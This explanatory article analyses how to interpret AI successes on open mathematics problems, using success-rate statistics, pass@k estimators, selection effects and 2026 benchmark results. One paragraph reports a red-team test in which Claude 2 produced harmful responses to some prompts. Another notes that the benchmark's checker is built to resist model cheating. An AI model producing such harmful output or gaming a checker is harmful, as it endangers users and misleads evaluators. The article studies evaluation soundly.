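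The denominator strengthens OpenAI's case. Without it, a sceptic could have supposed that the company had given the model 100,000 problems and published the few hundred it solved. Solving 6 percent of a set of open research problems is impressive, and 234 full solutions are too many to come from one lucky session. The solved problems don't seem to be only obscure ones either. Leech and colleagues count 90 of them among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If the model tried all 500, it solved 18 percent of them, and if it tried fewer, the share was higher. A ranking by AI systems is an unreliable guide to importance, but the result still differs greatly from the picture in January, when successes were clustered among the easier Erdős problems.

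The difference between January's 1 to 2 percent and October's 9 percent is not a reliable measure of the speed of progress. The problems were different, the budgets were probably different, and the January figure came from outsiders collecting attempts by many people. The same caution applies when Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with one of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model's success rate can fall simply because the problems are harder.

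Marcus's complaint is stronger when it concerns sessions. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the share as almost all. This partly answers his question about how the model worked, because for those results nobody steered the model through a long conversation or used a large team of agents.

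But a single prompt can be run many times. If OpenAI ran one session on each of the 4,000 problems, the success rate per session was 9.3 percent, the same as the rate per problem. If it ran ten sessions on each, and only one succeeded for each problem on the published list, the rate per session was about 0.9 percent. Both possibilities fit the statement that a published proof came from one prompt to one agent. The difference matters a great deal to a mathematician who hopes to use the model once on a problem of similar difficulty.

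The figures for computing power leave a similar gap. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues put this, very roughly, at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, which they say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. TechSpot describes it as a fraction of the millions of dollars' worth of computing power that OpenAI had used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

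All these figures are averages over results, and the failures cost money too. The model tried nearly eleven problems for every set of results that OpenAI published. If an unsuccessful problem cost as much as a successful one, the price was between about $1,100 and $11,000 per published result. It would be higher if the model gave up on hard problems only after using its whole budget. These are still small sums for solving an open problem, but they are about ten times what a reader would expect from the average that OpenAI gave.

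The 9.3 percent average is least informative about the most famous result, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The average describes the release as a whole and should not be used as the success rate for this theorem.

OpenAI published nothing on some 3,600 problems, so readers also can't tell how the model failed on them. It may have reported that it had found no proof, or it may have written a confident manuscript with an error many pages in. If it claimed a proof every time, more than nine in ten of its manuscripts were wrong, and readers could not tell this from the success rate alone. The ten summaries of the model's reasoning don't show how it failed, because all ten come from results that OpenAI chose to publish.

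## Calculating how much one success among many attempts shows

OpenAI reported how many problems its model tried for the October release, but not how many sessions it ran on each. Basic probability shows how much that missing number matters. Invented examples are best for this because we know their true success rate, which we never know for a real system.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a system has a probability p of proving a certain theorem in one session, and each session is an independent attempt, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. One session fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In every other case there is at least one proof, so:

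chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a system has a 1 percent chance of producing a proof in each session, the chance of at least one proof is 63 percent after 100 sessions and 95 percent after 300. Its owner will therefore almost always have a proof to publish after 300 sessions, even though the system fails in 99 sessions out of 100.

When p is small, the chance of at least one proof depends almost entirely on p × N, the expected number of successes. The chance is 63 percent when that number is one and 95 percent when it is three. A company whose model succeeds one-tenth as often can therefore make up for this by running ten times as many sessions. At $100 per session, a system with a 0.1 percent success rate needs about 3,000 sessions, or $300,000, for a 95 percent chance of a proof.

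Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins, applied the same reasoning to people after AI models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Math Olympiad. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she noted that models often generate several solutions and submit the strongest, and she compared this to several students working separately and handing in only the best answer. If five students each have a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, at least one of them solves it 83 percent of the time. Provided they can tell which answer is right, the five would look like one student with an 83 percent chance of solving it.

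### Why one proof supports three different verdicts

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company has either a weak system, which proves a certain theorem in 0.1 percent of sessions, or a strong one, which proves it in 10 percent. The company publishes a verified proof, and a reader wants to know which system the company has.

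If the company ran only one session, the strong system had a 10 percent chance of producing the proof and the weak system had a 0.1 percent chance. The proof therefore favours the strong system by 100 to 1.

Now suppose the company ran 1,000 sessions and says only that at least one succeeded. The strong system would almost certainly produce at least one proof, but the weak system would also do so 63 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.63, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the strong system, which is hardly any evidence.

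Finally, suppose the company publishes the full record, with exactly one success in 1,000 sessions. The success could have come in any of the N sessions, so the probability of exactly one is N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. For the weak system this is 37 percent. The strong system would succeed about 100 times on average, and its probability of succeeding only once is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The record favours the weak system by about 2 × 10⁴³ to 1.

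| Sessions run | Reader learns that at least one succeeded | Reader learns that exactly one succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 for the strong system | 100 to 1 for the strong system |
| 10 | 65 to 1 for the strong system | 39 to 1 for the strong system |
| 100 | 10.5 to 1 for the strong system | 307 to 1 for the weak system |
| 1,000 | 1.6 to 1 for the strong system | 2 × 10⁴³ to 1 for the weak system |

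Consider a reader who initially sees a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the company has the strong system. A proof from a single session should raise that chance to 92 percent. Learning only that at least one of 1,000 sessions produced a proof should raise it to just 15 percent, and the full record should lower it to almost zero.

Lean would accept the same proof in all three cases, but the conclusions about the system differ because the reader has different information in each. A weak system rarely finds a proof in a single session, so a success in the only session run is strong evidence that the system isn't weak. Over 1,000 sessions, a weak system and a strong one will both probably find a proof at least once, so learning only that at least one session succeeded barely helps to tell them apart. The full record also shows 999 failures, which point to a weak system because a strong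 one would almost never fail that often.

A single failure shows very little. The weak system fails 99.9 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, so one failure favours the weak system by 1.11 to 1. The ratios multiply, so about 44 failures cancel the 100 to 1 ratio in favour of the strong system from the success.

Readers often don't know how many sessions the company ran. Suppose one session and 1,000 are equally likely. The strong system then had a 55 percent chance of producing a proof and the weak system about 32 percent, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. That is almost as low as if readers knew there were 1,000 sessions, because a weak system that produced a proof almost certainly had 1,000 sessions rather than one. A company that succeeded in its only session therefore has a lot to gain from saying so, if readers believe it.

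Even the least informative announcement, "at least one success in 1,000", is strong evidence that a system has some real ability. A system that succeeds in one session in a billion would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a proof in 1,000 sessions. The announcement therefore favours the weak system over this one by about 630,000 to 1.

### Estimating a success rate from few attempts

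A real system can have any success rate, so someone with the attempt record needs a range of plausible values for p. The usual exact method comes from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. The lower end of its 95 percent interval is the success rate at which a system would have a 2.5 percent chance of getting at least as many successes as were observed, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5 percent chance of getting that many or fewer.

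| Record | Simple estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 success in 10 | 10% | 0.25% to 44.5% |
| 1 success in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 10 successes in 100 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 100 successes in 1,000 | 10% | 8.2% to 12.0% |

One success in one attempt is good evidence that a system's success rate isn't tiny, but the system might succeed one time in twenty or almost every time. After one success in 1,000 attempts, the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest, but all the plausible rates are low.

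These intervals assume that the reader would have seen the record whatever it contained. If 100 teams each try a problem once and only the team that succeeds announces its result, that team's record is one success in one attempt, but the 2.5 percent lower limit doesn't apply.

A team looking for a proof usually stops once it has one. This doesn't affect the comparison between the weak and strong systems, because the probability of 999 failures followed by a success is p × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹, which differs from the earlier formula only by a factor of 1,000 that cancels out of the ratio. But stopping at a success does distort the simple estimate. If the true rate is 1 percent and many teams run sessions until their first proof, the rates they calculate will average about 4.7 percent, because the teams that succeed early calculate very high rates.

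When there are no successes at all, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. The highest plausible rate is the one at which n straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 attempts with no successes, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. This is the earlier calculation in reverse, since 300 sessions at a 1 percent success rate had a 95 percent chance of producing a proof.

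By the same rule, a few failures don't prove much. Someone who runs a prompt 20 times without success can't rule out a success rate of nearly 14 percent. A sceptic who gives a model a famous problem twice and gets nonsense learns that the model isn't reliable on that problem, but learns very little about whether a company could get a proof from it in 1,000 sessions.

### Pass@k and how to estimate it

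For a single problem, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For a set of problems, it is the average over the set. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 handwritten problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts at each.

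To measure pass@k, Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem and calculated how often a random group of k of them would include a success. Pass@100 could also be measured by making only 100 attempts at each problem, but that gives just a yes or no for each one, and a single lucky attempt can change the answer.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If c of the n attempts succeeded, n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the possible groups contain only failures. The estimate is the share of groups that contain at least one success:

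estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model succeeds in two of ten attempts and the tester wants to estimate pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them include only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Any particular group of k attempts contains only failures with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all such groups that contain only failures, so its average over many repetitions is also (1 − p)ᵏ. The overlap between groups doesn't change this, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

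Putting the observed success rate directly into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too low an answer on average when k is above 1. In the example, this method gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

A single unbiased estimate can still be unreliable. With only one success, the formula simplifies to k/n. For the company with one proof from 1,000 sessions, the estimated pass@1 is 0.1 percent, pass@100 is 10 percent and pass@1,000 is 100 percent. The company could use the formula correctly and announce a pass@1,000 of 100 percent. But if the true success rate is 0.1 percent, a new campaign of the same size would find a proof only 63 percent of the time.

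### When sessions are not independent

All these formulas assume that sessions are independent. That is reasonable when each session starts the same model afresh on the same prompt, but less so when sessions share something that could help or hurt them all, such as an outline of the proof, notes from earlier work or a hint from the scaffold.

Suppose a company writes a proof outline and starts 100 sessions from it. One outline in ten is good, and a session has a 10 percent chance of success if its outline is good and no chance if it is bad. Averaged over outlines, each session has a 1 percent chance, so the formula for independent sessions gives a 63 percent chance of at least one proof. The real chance is 10 percent, because all 100 sessions share one outline. Running 1,000 sessions from the same outline wouldn't help. But if the company wrote ten outlines and ran ten sessions from each,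 its chance would rise to 49 percent.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measure the loss with a formula from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. It uses the correlation ρ between two attempts in the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

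In the outline example, ρ is 1/11, so 100 sessions are equivalent to only ten independent ones. However many sessions the company runs from that outline, they are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 11, independent sessions.

This effective number describes how precisely the attempts measure an average success rate. It doesn't give the exact chance of at least one proof, although Bay and Yearick show that correlation always lowers that chance below 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also treats putting the effective number into a binomial formula as a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from group to group.

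That paper also has a real example of why the grouping matters. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported that four produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of those four, about half of the sampled responses were that harmful. The rate per prompt was therefore about 1.2 percent, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users. OpenAI's October figures have the same gap between the rate per problem and the rate per session.

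Estimates of the correlation vary greatly with the task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when models rated the same items ten times, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking one model ten times whether a proof is correct may therefore add little to asking once. Bay and Yearick, however, report almost no dependence between separate attempts to solve the same problem. Results across a test set still look correlated, mainly because some problems are much harder than others.

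### Easy and hard problems behind one average

An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across problems. Chen and colleagues print three problems that Codex solved in 90, 17 and 0.5 percent of attempts, an average of about 36 percent. If Codex had a 36 percent chance on every problem, its chance of solving each one at least once in ten attempts would be about 99 percent. With the actual rates, those chances are almost 100, 84 and 5 percent, an average of about 63 percent.

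The same uncertainty affects the October release. If OpenAI ran one session on each of its 4,000 problems, the 372 sets of results could mean that the model had a 9.3 percent chance on every problem. A second session on each unsolved problem would then produce about 340 more on average. Or the model may have been almost certain to make progress on those 372 problems and had no chance on the rest, in which case a second round would produce nothing new. The actual chances probably fall between these two extremes, but the average success rate alone doesn't show how they varied across problems.

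*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated attempts, though it is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are obsolete. It allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent of the same bugs with a single attempt.

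More attempts could also make a weaker model look better than a stronger one. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs with five attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-4o fixed 24 percent with one attempt at each, and cost more than three times as much in total. Someone who saw only the percentages might pick the wrong model for work in which every attempt had to succeed.

Gemma's results also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If each attempt had had a 0.02 percent chance of success on every problem, Gemma would have solved about 86 percent of the problems with 10,000 attempts at each, instead of 7.1 percent. An older family of models called Pythia solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. By the rule of three, Pythia's success rate on any particular problem was probably below 0.03 percent. Repeated attempts therefore can't make up for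 having almost no ability at a task, which is another reason to take a success seriously.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, in results like these, the failure rate over a whole test set often shrinks slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, ten attempts leave only about a 0.1 percent chance of failure. The failure rate over the whole set shrinks much more slowly because a few problems with extremely low success rates remain unsolved long after the others are solved.

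Suppose, for example, that the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing k times in a row is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10 percent of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1 percent and 999 leave 0.1 percent. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts because the remaining problems are the hardest. More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the failure rate falls faster than any power of k if very few problems have success rates near zero.

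Schaeffer and colleagues used this idea to predict the results of large numbers of attempts from far fewer. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that such predictions depend on assumptions that the data can't fully check. Suppose a tester makes 16 attempts at each problem. If the model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 16 attempts 98 percent of the time, so the problem will usually look the same as one the model can never solve. With 1,000 attempts, the model would solve it at least once 63 percent of the time. Testing more problems with 16 attempts each doesn't fix this, because different mixtures of easy and hard problems can produce exactly the same results.

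When Singh and Singh applied this to the 2024 data, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, depending on the model and test. They want researchers to keep forecasts separate from measurements, though they don't reject the power-law forecasts. A company that ran 16 sessions per problem could therefore report its pass@16, but any figure for pass@1,000 would rest partly on assumptions.

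Even 10,000 attempts can leave some doubt about whether a model can solve a problem. In the same data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had no recorded success on 87 of 140 programming problems. Some of its rejected solutions may have been correct, because Brown and colleagues had found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

### When the better model depends on the number of attempts

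Because success rates vary between problems, one model can outperform another with one attempt per problem but do worse with many. Suppose model A solves half the problems in a set 10 percent of the time and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 1 percent of the time. With one attempt per problem, A solves 5 percent on average and B solves 1 percent. With 1,000 attempts per problem, A solves half of them and B solves almost all. A company that can make many attempts at each problem would do better with B, while someone who can make only one would do better with A.

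In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

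This result occurred because training raised the success rate on many problems towards 100 percent but also increased the number of problems the model never solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

A 2026 paper reproduced the reversal but disputed that conclusion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tested a small mathematics model before and after training with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. These are the shares of 500 mathematics problems that it solved:

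| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by the eighth attempt. But when the researchers followed individual problems on two benchmarks, they found that training made some previously unsolved problems solvable. These gains didn't show in the totals because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number of other problems.

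"Previously unsolved" here means no success in 256 attempts, which by the rule of three is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore have already existed but rarely produced a success. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight practice attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it then solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model did. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably cause the loss, at least in models of this size.

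The formula for at least one success helps explain why the losses occur. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Training typically uses a small group of attempts at each problem, often eight. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, only 7.7 percent of groups of eight contain a success. The other groups contain no success to reward, and updates from other problems can make the rare correct approach even rarer.

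Researchers also dispute whether success after thousands of attempts shows reasoning at all. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) note that a base model eventually solved every problem on a probability test with only 30 different answers. Random guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 100 attempts about 97 percent of the time. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at or above a chosen success rate, such as 20 or 80 percent, which gives no credit for rare lucky guesses.

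This is a serious objection to tests that check only a final number, but a much weaker one for proofs, because nobody can guess a long proof that Lean will accept. Yue and colleagues also found the reversal on programming tasks, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. When they read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems.

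The wider debate is unresolved, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a tentative consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving a task. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that settled open problems in 2026, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning added to those larger models. But they show that models can rank differently at 1,000 attempts than at one.

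## Reading tests that fix the problems in advance

A tester who chooses the problems, the number of attempts and the budget before running anything doesn't have to reconstruct the record of attempts afterwards. If the tester also publishes every result, including failures, outsiders can see the base rate (the success rate over all comparable attempts) and use it to interpret any single proof.

A fixed list of problems stops a company from dropping the ones its model fails to solve. A fixed number of attempts stops it from running 1,000 sessions and counting only the best one, and a fixed budget lets different models be compared with the same resources. But the tester still chooses the list, and the success rate applies only to problems like those on it, at that budget and with that scaffold.

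A model that has a 3 percent chance of solving each of 68 famous open problems, and tries each one once, has about an 87 percent chance of solving at least one. A company that ran this experiment privately would very probably have a solution to a famous problem to announce, whereas the public would see a score of around 3 percent if an independent tester ran it and published every result. An independent test similar to this took place in the late summer of 2026.

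### One attempt at each of 68 conjectures

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to address Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and leave out failures, costs and human help. From the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, Bloom chose those he thought hardest and most interesting. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. The final list has 68 conjectures covering 65 problems. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

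To score on a conjecture, a model has to prove it or its negation in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It works without human guidance or internet access, but it can start subagents, run a computer algebra system and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Lean's developers built the program that checks submissions and designed it to withstand deliberate cheating.

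Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3 percent. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1.

Astra's two results were substantial. Problem 74 concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be coloured with two colours so that lines hardly ever join points of the same colour, yet need infinitely many colours if no line may do so. Astra proved that a graph close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours. Problem 126 concerns the number of different primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that this number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős wanted any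 improvement. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

By the exact method described earlier, Astra's two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.4 and 10 percent. For the models that solved nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4 percent, or 5.3 percent by the two-sided method used for Astra. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because these figures are calculated as if the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems. Bloom chose them by hand, and seven concern the same kind of object, so one new idea could conceivably settle several at once.

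The ranges for Astra and the other models overlap, so the scores alone don't clearly separate any two of them. If Astra and Fable 5 were equally good and two of their 136 attempts succeeded, both successes would be Astra's about 25 percent of the time. Comparing Astra with all four other models together gives stronger evidence of a difference. If all five were equally good, both successes would be Astra's only about 4 percent of the time. But that figure is fair only if one had picked Astra as the favourite beforehand, and there is some reason to do so because it is the newest model.

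Fable 5's score of zero out of 68 is the most instructive of the five, because people had used the same model in July to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The counterexample is still correct and still shows that Fable 5 can contribute to settling a famous problem. But anyone who had concluded from it that Fable 5 would solve a fair share of famous problems would have predicted a much better score. The counterexample was a poor basis for that prediction because the conditions were different. It is unusually easy to check, and nobody outside knows what the search for it required.

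### What happened when Astra tried again

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold. They warn that these attempts were unsystematic and don't count as a benchmark score. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate | Cost of each success |
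|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | 54% to 100% | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | $617 |

All five proofs passed the same Lean check, so a reader who saw only the proofs couldn't tell that Astra found one of them every time and another only once in three tries. An announcement that Astra had settled problem 74 would have described something it does more often than not, while the same announcement about problem 548 would have left out two failures. Astra's true success rate on problem 548 could be almost anything.

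Even the difference between six out of six and one out of three could be due to chance. If Astra were equally good at both problems, the two failures in the nine attempts would both fall on problem 548 about 8 percent of the time.

The repeats, unlike an average, show whether Astra had a 3 percent chance on every conjecture or was nearly certain to solve two of them and had little chance on the rest. If it had a 3 percent chance on problem 74, the probability of its five further successes there would have been about one in 40 million. The second reading is therefore much closer to the truth, and Astra would probably solve the same two conjectures again if somebody reran the benchmark.

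The extra attempts also make the comparison between models clearer, at least on conjectures 74 and 126. The comparison should exclude Astra's original successes, because they are the reason for looking at these two problems. Astra then succeeded in all eight of its further attempts, while the four other models had failed in all eight of theirs. If the five models were equally good at these problems, this split would occur about once in 4,400 times. The changes to the scaffold complicate the comparison slightly, but a larger budget can't explain the split, because each of Astra's successes on these problems cost less than $300.

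On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126, so Astra was not just repeating one lucky argument. This is about as strong as evidence of a real ability gets, but it covers only two problems.

At the other extreme, Astra failed every completed attempt at 56 conjectures, with two to five attempts at each and 172 in all. Pooling these attempts makes Astra look worse than it is, because the conjectures were grouped by the fact that every attempt failed, which is the usual selection effect in reverse. The rule of three would put its success rate on such problems below 1.7 percent, but adding back the three conjectures that it solved only some of the time gives 4 successes in 182 attempts, or 2.2 percent. The record for any single conjecture is thin, since three failures in a row are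 compatible with a success rate as high as 63 percent.

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five solved conjectures, or over $44,000 each. Paying for more attempts yields more theorems, but each additional one tends to cost more because the problems that are easy for the model get solved first.

### How far to trust a score of 3 percent

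Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalizing it, particularly if the argument relies on known theorems that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Epoch AI gives the example of the 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which a later project needed 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalize. A model with $300 to spend could hardly have written that much code, even if it had found the argument in the first hour.

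The software that enforced the budget used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra cost about twice as much, so the attempts that reached the limit had actually spent between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less.

This correction removed one result, a disproof of problem 1, which Astra had found during the benchmark run for $405. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 instead of 2. The correction can't undo every effect of the error, because Astra could see its remaining budget while it worked. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

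These scores date from September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. OpenAI's October release settled many of them at once. A quarter of the problems, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, were thus solved in about two months, so 3 percent is out of date as the limit of what AI can do with problems like these.

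The list, however, includes every solution by anyone, with or without AI, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so the 17 problems don't amount to a success rate of 25 percent. The benchmark score, by contrast, describes one model that tries each problem once.

The solved problems also complicate later tests, because a published solution may enter the training data of new models, which could then reproduce the proof instead of finding it. As of late October this had not affected any score, because Epoch AI had evaluated no model with a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. For newer models, it can exclude problems solved before the cutoff. If that removed all 17, only 51 would remain, and a model that solved none of them could still have a success rate of up to about 6 percent.

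### When a success by any system counts

In the First Proof project, working mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have already answered but not yet published, so every problem has a solution that no model can have read. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round of ten such problems in May and June 2026. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

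Anyone could take part in the first round, in February, and nobody verified how the answers were produced. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves, for at most 24 hours and with no human help. Thirty expert referees then graded the answers, two or three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if the editors judged from the referees' reports that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

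Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were scaffolds that university teams had built around commercial models. The four systems submitted 39 answers instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service left one system without an answer to problem 6.

The headline figure was seven of the ten problems receiving at least one passing answer. Counting the editors' decisions separately for each system gives a different result.

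| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | | 7 | about $9,116 |

No single system passed on seven problems, so to get seven passing answers, a mathematician would have had to run at least two systems and know which answer to trust each time. Of the 39 answers, 17 (44 percent) passed, which is the relevant figure for someone who picks up one of the manuscripts at random. The number of problems that at least one system passed can also rise but never fall as more systems enter, even if the new ones are no better.

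How much it rises depends on whether the systems succeed on the same problems. If these four had succeeded independently at the rates in the table, at least one would have passed on about nine problems out of ten. Together they passed on only seven, because their successes overlapped heavily. The UCLA system and plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on exactly the same five problems, unsurprisingly, since both relied on the same model. ProofCouncil, which also relied mainly on that model, passed on four of those five and two others.

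The one ProofCouncil missed was problem 6, where it had no answer to submit because the service failed. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved the problem otherwise. This explains why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system "six or seven" out of ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) keeps problem 6 in ProofCouncil's denominator. That is right for users, who would have received no answer, though someone interested only in ProofCouncil's mathematical ability could reasonably leave the problem out.

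With only ten problems, six passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, and five passes with one from 19 to 81 percent. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer ProofCouncil to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, which cost about one twenty-seventh as much. Momus is also hard to judge because, according to its makers, timeouts or similar faults corrupted parts of its run.

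The same underlying model appears in the table three times, with different costs and scores. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators of research mathematics should assess the whole workflow, including the tools, the resources and any human intervention. Several of them helped build the UCLA system, so they had seen how much of the work happens outside the model.

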